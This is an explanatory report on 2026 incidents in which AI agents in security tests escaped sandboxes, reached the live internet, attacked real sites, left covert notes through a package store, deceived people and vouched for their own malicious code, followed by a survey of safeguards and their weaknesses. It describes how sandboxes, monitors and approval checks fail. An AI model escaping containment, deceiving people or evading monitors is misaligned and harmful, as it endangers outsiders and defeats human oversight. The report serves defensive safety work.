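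This matters because completing the chain would take sustained effort. An agent whose only goal is to finish an exercise has little reason to keep running after the exercise ends. Before then, it could still seek more computing power or more copies of itself, as the models in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* did. An agent with an impossible task might also never reach a natural stopping point.

### Official ratings of the risk

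More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, which came out in February, before the summer's incidents. The report describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. It judged that current systems lacked the abilities to cause this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also reported that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

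Anthropic has rated the risk from its own models three times in less than a year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which focused on Claude Opus 4, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the rating, although it doubted some of the arguments. In February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was its most capable model, Anthropic again rated the risk as very low.

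The company raised its rating to "low" in August, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It had not identified a new route to catastrophe. By Mowshowitz's account, the company thought its detailed arguments still pointed to a very low risk from the pathways it had studied, but chose the higher rating out of caution.

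The August assessment was already somewhat out of date when it appeared. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published it on 14 August, but it covered only the period up to 15 July. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of Mythos 5's attack on GitHub. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, could have asked for an outside review but didn't.

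Anthropic doesn't attach probabilities to "low" and "very low", so we can't compare its ratings with the one in 100,000 above or work out how much the risk had risen. Mowshowitz disputed several of the company's claims, including its confidence that it could stop a model from escaping with its own weights. He still agreed with a rating of "low", because he thought that even if every claim was probably right, there was too much uncertainty to justify "very low".

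## Which safeguards limit what a model can do with code and a network?

A bakery that uses an AI agent to prepare its tax figures can let the agent read sales records but not pay suppliers. It can also keep the agent off the internet, or require the owner's approval before the agent files anything. Most such precautions are older than AI agents, because companies already had to guard against faulty programs, careless employees and intruders.

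These precautions act on three of the four factors in the formula for P(harm): whether the agent has the means to do harm, whether it tries, and whether anything stops it. They don't change the fourth, the model's skill. Agents got past several of these precautions in the incidents of 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed how they run their tests.

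### Sandboxes

The bakery's owner could copy the sales records into a sandbox, which is sealed off from the rest of the computer. If the agent then deleted the copies by mistake, the originals would be safe.

How well a sandbox confines a program depends partly on what it shares with the computer it runs on. A *container* gives each program its own files and view of the computer, but all the containers on a machine share the core of one operating system, and a flaw in that core can let a program escape. A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, so a program has to break through that system and then through the software that runs the virtual machine. Virtual machines use more memory than containers and usually start more slowly, which matters to a company that runs thousands of agents at once.

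OpenAI's research agents worked in containers, but since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has required high-risk or untrusted code from its models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It has also put network controls on each sandbox and a separate set around the whole group of machines, so that an agent that gets past one set still faces the other.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a search through transcripts of the company's recent tests of unreleased models. In tests run inside its own sandbox tools, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something forbidden outside. It did find that staff had set up some sandboxes wrongly and that models had exploited these mistakes, though without compromising any outside system. Anthropic has moved its riskiest hacking tests to stronger isolation, and it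 now tells unreleased models to try to break out so that staff can fix the weaknesses the models find.

At Anthropic, then, setup mistakes have been a more common problem than true break-outs. OpenAI's agents showed that break-outs happen too.

A sandbox does not prevent harm that an agent causes through a connection it is allowed to use. In the July test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, agents attacked strangers through the internet access that AISI had given them. A sandbox may also fail to hide who is running it. In one AISI experiment, an agent worked out from its situation, and from what it knew of the institute's work, that it was inside a sandboxed test. Such an agent could leak what it has learned through the requests it sends to outside services.

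### Minimal permissions and short-lived credentials

An agent with minimal permissions has only the access that its task requires. The bakery's agent could read the sales records but not change them, and it would have no access to the bank account. This limits the damage an agent can do if it goes wrong, whatever the cause.

Developers often give agents more access than they need because it is convenient. OpenAI gave many of its research agents one shared login for the internal package store. According to OpenAI, agents built their first message board using only that login, without exploiting any flaw. A login that let them fetch packages but not upload files would probably have prevented this. In early July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new work and restricted the kinds of request agents could make to the store. Within days, agents found another way to leave notes there.

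Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that prove a program is allowed to use something. A short-lived credential stops working after a set time, perhaps an hour. If the bakery's agent accidentally saved its login in a public file, the login would no longer work for someone who found the file a week later.

Agents in the 2026 incidents repeatedly used credentials that would have been useless if they had expired. Hugging Face users had left some of these exposed on the internet. OpenAI (2026) reports that in the AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public view.

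Credential expiry gives much less protection against an agent that misuses its own login during a task, since an agent can do a lot in an hour. It also fails if the agent can reach the system that issues new ones. Anthropic therefore asks outside testers to keep the keys for using the model outside the sandbox. In a security drive that began in April, before the July incidents, Anthropic had also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold customer data or model weights.

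### Asking a person first

An agent can also stop before a risky step, show a person what it is about to do and wait for approval. The bakery's agent might read a month of sales without asking but need the owner's approval to file the tax return. This works well when there are few such steps and the person understands them.

An agent that writes software may take hundreds of steps a day. Someone who has approved ninety harmless commands may approve the next without reading it, a problem known as approval fatigue.

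In this invented example, an agent asks for approval 100 times a day, 250 days a year, and one request in 1,000 is harmful, so 25 of the year's 25,000 requests are harmful. The reviewer catches 90% of the harmful requests when reading carefully but only 20% when tired. In the last row of the table, software picks out the five requests it rates riskiest each day, and these include 90% of the harmful ones.

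| What the person reviews | Requests to read in a year | Harmful steps that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, carefully | 25,000 | 2.5 |
| Everything, while tired | 25,000 | 20 |
| The five riskiest each day, carefully | 1,250 | About 5 |

It would be best for a person to review all of a model's requests carefully, but hardly anyone could keep that up. Reviewing a small, well-chosen set that software selects works nearly as well, with a twentieth of the reading. The result depends on how well the software selects, because the person never sees the requests it lets through.

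Two widely used coding agents have a similar safeguard. OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode, which OpenAI recommends to customers. When an action requires extra permissions, a second model examines it before it runs and either blocks it or asks the user. Auto-review therefore examines fewer actions if the user grants broad permissions at the start. Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which classifiers block dangerous actions while the agent works on its own.

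### Closing the network

The bakery's agent can add up a year's sales without an internet connection, and many agents with much harder jobs can also work offline. Leaving the connection off removes the means of doing most of the harm seen in the 2026 incidents. All three organisations have moved towards making this the norm.

AISI already restricted network access closely in its other tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it has now tightened the controls on its simulated networks too, and staff must justify any internet access they grant.

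Under the rules that Anthropic set in August for outside testers, a hacking test has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model, which runs on other computers. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond the test's limits. Anthropic applied stricter limits to itself in October, when it cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

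When an agent needs to reach only a few sites, its operator can block all others with an allowlist. A bakery's agent, for example, might be able to contact only the tax office's website. The operator has to choose safe sites and make sure the agent can't edit the list. OpenAI is restricting its research computers to a small set of approved destinations, and is adding controls to stop agents, or any service they have taken over, from opening new network paths.

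### Indirect paths to the internet

Cutting off an agent's own internet connection doesn't keep it offline if it can get online through another computer, such as OpenAI's internal package store. Repairing one flaw in that computer still leaves a path to the internet for an agent that finds another flaw. OpenAI repaired the store and resumed its tests, and a day later its agents were back on the internet. On 20 July OpenAI blocked its research environment from using the store, and it later removed the store from that environment.

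Staff could choose in advance the packages that agents can install and copy them to a computer that can't reach the internet. An agent that took over this computer would gain little besides the packages. But an agent that needed a missing package would be stuck, and stuck agents were the most likely to look for a way out.

Under OpenAI's new rules, its high-risk research work can reach the web only through a caching service, and only for tasks that require it. A cache keeps copies of web pages, so an agent can read a copy without contacting the site that published it. The protection is weaker if the cache fetches live pages on request, because those requests reach the real site. In May, agents in separate research work used OpenAI's existing cache to create a repository on Hugging Face. The company now allows live fetching for other research only case by case.

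### Checking that a closed environment is closed

The break-ins during Anthropic's tests happened in an environment that everyone involved thought was closed. Irregular, the company that built it, also tested OpenAI's models. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that another mistake in Irregular's setup had let a model onto the internet, where it broke into a real website whose address happened to match the name of the exercise's fictional target. The model didn't need a sophisticated way to reach the internet, and it appeared to use only a basic weakness to break into the site.

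As a simple check, a program inside the sandbox could try to contact an outside address before each test and cancel the test if it gets an answer. Anthropic now requires outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The testers should also have the model look for weaknesses, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. During these trials, the model has no internet access, people supervise it closely, and it has instructions to stop and report if it gets out.

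Anthropic recommends extensive trial runs to check whether an agent can escape its test environment before the real test begins. If an agent escapes in one run in 1,000, and the runs are independent, 20 trial runs have about a 2% chance of revealing the weakness, and it takes roughly 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%. A tester who does only a few trial runs and then runs the real test thousands of times could easily discover the weakness during the real test.

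A check can also go out of date. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together open an unintended gap. It is building tools that use its own models to test its defences regularly.

### Written limits

An agent's instructions can affect whether it tries something harmful. Anthropic now wants every prompt for a hacking test to name the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It also wants testers to write these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

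In Anthropic's incidents, the claim that the model had no internet access was false. When a model is told this and then gets online, the contradiction is some reason to question whether anything it sees is real. An instruction to stay off the internet applies even if someone has left the connection open.

Written limits also have to cover what an agent is likely to try. According to OpenAI, AISI's instructions in July named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, but did not mention the live internet. AISI says it was previously unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions.

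The evidence on whether models obey explicit limits is mixed. A prominent prohibition stopped Mythos 5 in most of AISI's replays, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they often recognised that doing so was out of bounds. Clear limits take almost no effort to write, so they are worth including even if they only work some of the time. They can't replace a closed network, and AISI now holds that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries.

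AISI and Anthropic have also added checks that a task can be solved by the permitted route. An agent that can complete it within the rules has less reason to break them.

### Classifiers and live monitors

Misuse classifiers block prohibited work, such as writing malware, while a live monitor checks whether an agent is staying within its task. A classifier for cyberattacks would probably not have flagged the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police, because the tip contained no code.

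Anthropic built a live monitor after the July incidents. When it detects an agent aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly reaching the internet, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also built a modified version for training, designed so that the model wouldn't gain by learning to evade it. Outside testers must have their own monitor for the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and must give it a description of what the test allows.

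AISI had no real-time monitoring of its agents in July. It has since introduced it, and the monitoring can flag or block actions outside a test's limits.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both checked whether their safeguards would have caught the incidents.

| Safeguard | What the company tested it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's live blocking monitors | The behaviours in its break-ins | Caught them reliably |
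| Claude Fable 5's misuse classifiers | Anthropic's three main incidents | Would have blocked all three |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The same three incidents | Would have blocked two |
| Anthropic's newer after-the-fact monitors | The same three incidents | Would have missed one, involving Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI's misuse safeguards | Work on the hacking test behind the Hugging Face attack | Would have flagged it as unsafe |
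| Codex's auto-review | A set of runs from the Hugging Face attack | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run |
| OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning | The Hugging Face attack | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |

These results make it likely that the same agents would have done much less harm with ordinary product safeguards switched on. They are weaker evidence about future incidents, because the companies tested their own safeguards on a handful of cases and already knew what the agents had done. Some of the monitors were built after the incidents, so their designers could prepare for exactly this behaviour. Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of its four incidents, which may be a better test of Anthropic's account.

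The one miss matters because it was the incident that worried Anthropic most. It suggests that a company shouldn't rely on reading transcripts afterwards, even when a capable model does the reading. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, says more generally that many monitoring techniques are new, and that researchers don't yet understand well how effective they are or where they fail.

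### False alarms and the decision to stop

To judge a monitor, one has to know how often it stops harmless work as well as how many incidents it catches, because a monitor that blocked every action would have caught every incident.

Serious incidents have been so rare that even a monitor with a small error rate would raise mostly false alarms. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs among 141,006. A monitor that caught 99% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 1,410 false alarms and six real ones. If each false alarm took half an hour to rule out, staff would spend about 705 hours on them. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, there would be about 14 false alarms, which would take seven hours to rule out.

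Staff who see many false alarms may start to assume the next one is false too, which is another form of approval fatigue. An alarm also doesn't help if the person who receives it lets the agent continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The most serious alerts go, at any hour, to someone who can end the experiment. If the team can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, it should pause the work. OpenAI is also developing ways to end a test automatically when nobody responds and to stop every run of a particular test or agent at once.

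Under these rules, whoever wants to continue must show that the activity is harmless. In June, staff would have had half an hour to do so, and they could hardly have succeeded, because they had already linked the activity to agents using the package store as a message board and a route through the network.

### What the safeguards cost

After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and it wasn't ready to resume most of its testing until about 1 October, two months later. Several AISI teams worked on the changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

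Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments, some of which were still closed at the end of August. The security drive in the spring had already taken roughly 150 product engineers from their usual work, and product teams had stopped developing most new features. The drive included blocking outgoing traffic from the company's computing clusters by default, but it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, where the July incidents happened.

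On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the hacking, and of the models derived from it.

Closed tests can also be less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test. If a model seems harmless only because it couldn't download an ordinary tool, its developer may release it with too few protections. Irregular runs such tests as a business, so it has an interest in this argument, but AISI also left internet access on to make its testing more realistic.

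One compromise is to give the model an imitation of the internet. This protects outsiders, but Anthropic suspects that practice on imitations has made its models too quick to treat real websites as fake.

For an ordinary business, the main drawback of restricting an agent is that it becomes less useful. The bakery's owner will be tempted to give the agent access to the bank account after having to look up payment records for it a few times. Developers are similarly tempted to loosen an agent's restrictions when it stops overnight to wait for approval.

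Most of the new rules are also voluntary, or apply only to some users. Anthropic's rules for outside testers cover organisations that run hacking tests on models with reduced safeguards. In August, Anthropic was still writing companion rules for those with access to Mythos 5, which runs without misuse classifiers for cyberattacks. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out plans to work with AI companies on shared practices, which could later inform formal standards, but AISI isn't seeking to make them compulsory.

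### Safeguards, links and known weaknesses

In the table below, "means", "trying" and "stopping" refer to the last three factors in the formula for P(harm).

| Safeguard | Link it acts on | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Means | Flaws in the software underneath, setup mistakes, and harm through permitted connections |
| Minimal permissions | Means | People grant more access than the task needs |
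| Short-lived credentials | Means | An agent can do harm before they expire, or may obtain new ones |
| No connection by default | Means | Other computers may offer an indirect path, and some tasks become impossible |
| Allowlist | Means | Approved sites may let an agent publish or send things |
| Internal copies of packages | Means | The computer that holds them may have its own connection |
| Checks that the environment is closed | Means | Short trials miss rare ways out, and later changes can open new ones |
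| Clear written scope | Trying | Models sometimes ignore it, and it may not cover every case |
| Human approval | Stopping | Approval fatigue |
| Misuse classifiers | Stopping | Often off in capability tests, and blind to harm that looks like ordinary work |
| Live blocking monitors | Stopping | False alarms, and little evidence yet from new kinds of incident |
| After-the-fact monitors | Stopping further harm | The first harm has already happened, and one such monitor would have missed a serious incident |

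## Which safeguards protect people from being manipulated?

A developer can cut an agent's network connection or cancel its login, but neither step helps much if the agent can still write to someone who has their own login, such as the school technician in the earlier example. Most useful agents write to people, and any message can be used to persuade them.

Manipulative messages are also hard to filter out. "The head teacher has already agreed" is helpful if true and deceptive if false, and a filter can't determine which from the message alone. The developer also has no control over the technician. OpenAI could remove its package store after agents broke through it, but no developer can retrain everyone its agents might write to.

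### Training for honesty

One defence is to train the model not to lie. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the Hugging Face attack, describes applying alignment training at more stages of a model's development. This includes training models to be more honest about their actions, capabilities and limitations.

An honest agent wouldn't falsely claim to have the head teacher's approval or invent a colleague to vouch for it. It could still exploit the technician's guilt over last week's mistake without lying, because the mistake happened. Models in the persuasion experiments changed opinions largely by supplying facts, and facts can mislead when a model leaves out other relevant ones.

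A model can also be honest about itself without being honest with everyone. For example, it could lie to the technician and then accurately describe the lie to its user.

### Testing for manipulation

Developers have to measure manipulation to find out whether training has worked. Many tests give a model a fixed set of prompts or have it talk to another AI playing a person. Akbulut and colleagues object that these tests can show a model trying to manipulate but not whether it would succeed, because manipulation succeeds only when a real person changes their mind.

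Researchers who study manipulation in experiments with real people can't ethically cause them serious harm, so they have to measure low-stakes choices and hope that the results carry over to more important ones.

Manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict success in these experiments, so a developer who trains a model to make fewer appeals to guilt can't assume it has become less influential. Results also varied by country and subject. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the model was least effective on health, and that success in one subject didn't predict success in another.

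Google DeepMind bases its manipulation tests of Gemini models on this work. In March 2026 it still planned to study how a model's abilities as an agent affect manipulation. The published experiments therefore don't show how a model would treat a technician who was preventing it from finishing a task.

### Company policies on persuasion

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do if they find one. In 2025, OpenAI and Google moved in opposite directions on persuasion.

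In February of that year, OpenAI (2025) still named persuasion among the risks its framework covered. In April, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it. Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
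- The danger is new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to repair.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit the criteria, but didn't say which ones it failed to meet. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. In the meantime, OpenAI said it would rely on investigating misuse and on its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying.

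Fortune (2025) reported that the changes to OpenAI's framework divided safety experts. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on the list of capabilities OpenAI would study and might later track. He had considered its inclusion one of the best features of the first version, because other companies' frameworks left persuasion out.

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to add severe harm. Before releasing such a model, Google would have to make a documented case that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the threshold exploratory.

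Google keeps manipulation as a risk category but recommends less security against theft for models in that category than for models that could automate AI research. It reasons that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. The same reasoning may explain why persuasion fits OpenAI's criteria poorly, since a slow shift in opinion is neither immediate nor clearly irreversible.

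OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a limited way. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, lists manipulation beside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI sets three levels of risk for each of the others but none for manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand. In August 2026 the company said it would also revise the Preparedness Framework, but its announcement didn't mention persuasion.

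Both companies worry mainly about people who use a model to sway others, for example in an election. Monitoring is fairly well suited to catching this, because a large campaign leaves a trail of accounts and messages. It is less suited to catching an agent that deceives one technician to finish a task, because the deception may take only one short exchange.

Google's manipulation threshold also triggers these safeguards only when the company releases a model to outside users, so it wouldn't protect a stranger from an agent in an internal test. OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closer to covering this case because it includes social engineering under "long-range autonomy", but the company studies that capability without formally tracking it.

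### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The ban applies only if these systems distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

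Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of chatbots and other systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

California has had a narrower disclosure law since 2019, which prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A second Californian law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it human. If they know a user is a minor, they must also show a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break.

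These laws would do little for the school technician. The rules on purchases, votes and companion chatbots wouldn't cover an agent that asks for a password while updating a website. Article 50 applies to systems meant to talk to people, which may not include a coding agent that emails a stranger on its own initiative. Disclosure rules also depend on a company knowing what its product will do, but an overreaching agent does something the company didn't intend.

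### Do labels and warnings reduce persuasion?

Telling people they are dealing with an AI seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was about a tenth of a point, well within chance, although nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

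In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested how disclosure affects a chatbot's persuasiveness in live conversations, in the week before Article 50 began to apply. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to the same chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies. It shifted opinions by 12.6 points when people saw no disclosure and by 13.1 points when they saw a prominent AI label. The shift was 6.3 points when people saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and its order to conceal its goal.

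The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, at least 98% knew afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, though they may not have known that it was trying to change their minds.

Disclosing a chatbot's instructions requires someone who knows them and is willing to reveal them. A company that doesn't know its agent means to deceive a technician can't disclose it. A general warning avoids this problem. Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that such a warning can help protect people against political persuasion by AI (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*). In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants first read a few sentences explaining that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively.

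The warnings cut the change in political opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). The combined reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the AI would argue for didn't add a significant benefit. The warnings seem to have made people warier of persuasion, but they didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI overall.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping experiment, found no statistically significant benefit from warning people that a chatbot would promote some products and labelling those products "Sponsored". The persuasion rate was 55.5%, 5.7 percentage points lower than without the warning and labels. Shoppers may be so used to sponsored products that they give the label little attention. When the chatbot promoted products without any warning, only 22.3% of people noticed a bias.

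None of these experiments involved a request for a password, but the earlier hypothetical example of 500 employees illustrates the effect a similar reduction might have. If a warning halved each employee's chance of handing over a login, from 0.5% to 0.25%, the agent's chance of getting at least one login would fall from 92% to 71%, assuming nobody reported the message. A warning would help more if it also led people to report the message. Its effect could fade as people see it repeatedly, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution about the disclosure they tested.

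### The case for labels anyway

The main objection to AI labels is that a good argument is just as good when a machine makes it. A sound reason for the technician to update the website's software, for example, is still sound after the technician learns it came from an AI. Gallegos and colleagues think this may explain their result, since models tend to persuade with evidence and logic, which people find credible whatever the source.

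Some earlier research seems to contradict this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when researchers attributed them to an AI instead of a human. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of political messages don't necessarily match the messages' effect on their opinions.

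Defenders of labels can reply that labels have purposes besides reducing persuasion. Labels help people decide what to read and may slow the spread of AI-generated material. They could also matter more if models began to rely on personal stories, which are much less persuasive when readers know the storyteller has no life experience. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that their result may not apply to social media feeds, where people often can't tell who or what wrote a post. They favour keeping the AI label and adding a disclosure of intent.

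Labels may also be more useful against a false identity than against an argument. If a second account assures the technician that the agent's request is genuine, the assurance is persuasive because it seems to come from another person. A label showing that one AI runs both accounts would remove that reason to believe it. The experiments on opinions didn't test this. An agent willing to invent a supporter is unlikely to label its own accounts, so somebody else has to check them.

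### Checks at the receiving end

A school technician who receives a password request can phone the head teacher, using the number in the staff directory rather than one from the message, and ask whether the request is genuine. The technician then doesn't have to judge whether the message is manipulative, and more persuasive writing doesn't help an agent, because the decision no longer depends on the message. The technician might skip the call when a request sounds urgent, so a school would do better to require it for every password request.

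Review by a second person helps if that person checks independently. A second check adds much less if it tends to fail whenever the first does, for instance because the second reviewer trusts the first instead of checking. The same applied to the monitoring team's two chances to stop an agent in the earlier calculation. The organisation also has to know that the second reviewer is a real person with no connection to whoever made the request.

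People can test software from a stranger on an isolated computer before giving it access to anything important. In July 2026, a maintainer on GitHub rejected malicious code from Claude Mythos 5 after a student had tested it in a sandbox, even though a second account run by the model had vouched for it. The isolated computer shouldn't hold real credentials, because it could leak them, as the security company's scanner did in the PyPI attack.

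Websites can limit what new accounts do, for instance by holding their submissions for review or restricting how many people they can message. These limits slow an agent that needs several identities and give people time to notice it. They don't stop an agent that takes over an established account, and they also hinder honest newcomers.

All these checks take time, and some people have less of it than others. A bank can employ a team to verify requests, but a volunteer who maintains a small software project in the evenings may have no second reviewer. Agents make checking harder by sending more requests than people can check. The volunteer can still leave an unfamiliar change unmerged until someone has time to test it, though this delays honest contributors.

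## Could the three have been withheld, and at what cost?

The safeguards described so far apply to models that can already write code, go online and persuade people. Under Tegmark's don't-do list, developers would have withheld all three from the beginning. The three differ greatly in how feasible that was and what would have been lost.

### A model that can't program

A developer could remove most computer programs from a model's training text fairly easily, because software can recognise them, but it would lose customers. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, and coding's share was growing in the separate service for outside developers. These figures cover only Claude, which is popular with programmers, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

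Training on code also seems to help models with tasks unrelated to programming. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a model trained on code did better on most reasoning tasks than a larger model trained only on text. The first had 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the second had 13 billion. One explanation, which *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) takes from earlier research, is that programs break problems into ordered steps and a computer can check whether the programs work.

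Other findings are more mixed. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared training mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Among models with a billion parameters, those trained on more code scored better on social reasoning but worse on physical common sense. Every mixture was at least a quarter code, so the comparison can't show what happens without any. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) distinguishes adding code to a fixed amount of text from replacing some of the text with code. A developer who dropped code could replace it with other text, and might lose less than the simplest comparisons suggest. All these experiments used small models, so it is uncertain how much a leading model would lose.

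A less drastic policy would keep ordinary programming and withhold only practice at hacking. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that Anthropic experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's hacking abilities during training, while its coding improved considerably. Opus 4.7 was still one of the models that broke into a real company during Anthropic's tests, because basic techniques were enough.

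Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on hacking tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 still became much better at them because it had become more capable in general. It came close to Claude Mythos 5 at finding weaknesses in software but remained far behind at turning them into working attacks. Withholding the training may have caused some of the gap in building attacks, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much.

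### Refusing a connection on someone else's behalf

Internet access is much easier to withhold, because whoever runs a model can turn access on or off without retraining anything. A museum could keep its agent offline while the agent catalogues paintings, then connect it for an afternoon to check auction records. The main drawback is that an offline agent can't look up anything recent or do anything online for its owner.

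Each operator can keep only its own copy of a model offline. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can recommend keeping such a model offline, but a person running it at home can connect it to a browser in a few minutes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that after an open release, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and others can remove its safeguards. Open models also have benefits, such as letting a hospital keep its data on its own computers, and AISI depends on them for some of its safety research.

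### Two ways to withhold knowledge

Developers can keep knowledge from a model by *filtering*, which means removing the relevant text before training. They can also train the model on everything and try to remove the knowledge afterwards, which researchers call *unlearning*.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of filtering, concerns biology. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of them, they first removed text related to knowledge that could bear on biological weapons. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. Their stricter filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A gentler version used a classifier to put harmless documents back in the final phase of training. Filtering used less than 1%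 as much computing power as training.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. They did no better than chance on one form of the biology test, which scored each possible answer separately so that a model couldn't compare the options. The researchers then tried to teach the missing knowledge back with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times better than models with the best safeguards added after training.

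O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a very large amount of training, and that anyone able to do it could probably do more. They think finding good material would be harder, since the research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) adds that missing information may not be the only reason these models relearned slowly, because relearning speed also depends on how a model's weights are arranged.

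Unlearning has a worse record. It usually leaves much of the knowledge in the model but makes it harder to reach, so a little further training can bring it back. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, a safeguard of this kind quickly stopped working after further training on harmless encyclopaedia text. Most methods also require a list of what the model should forget, and harmful requests can take too many forms to list. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) proposes listing what the model should keep and making it forget everything else. That could suit a model with one job, but for a general assistant that list would be enormous.

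*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared several methods using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It measured how much medical text each model needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. The results below are for models with about a billion parameters.

| Method | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
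| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 times |
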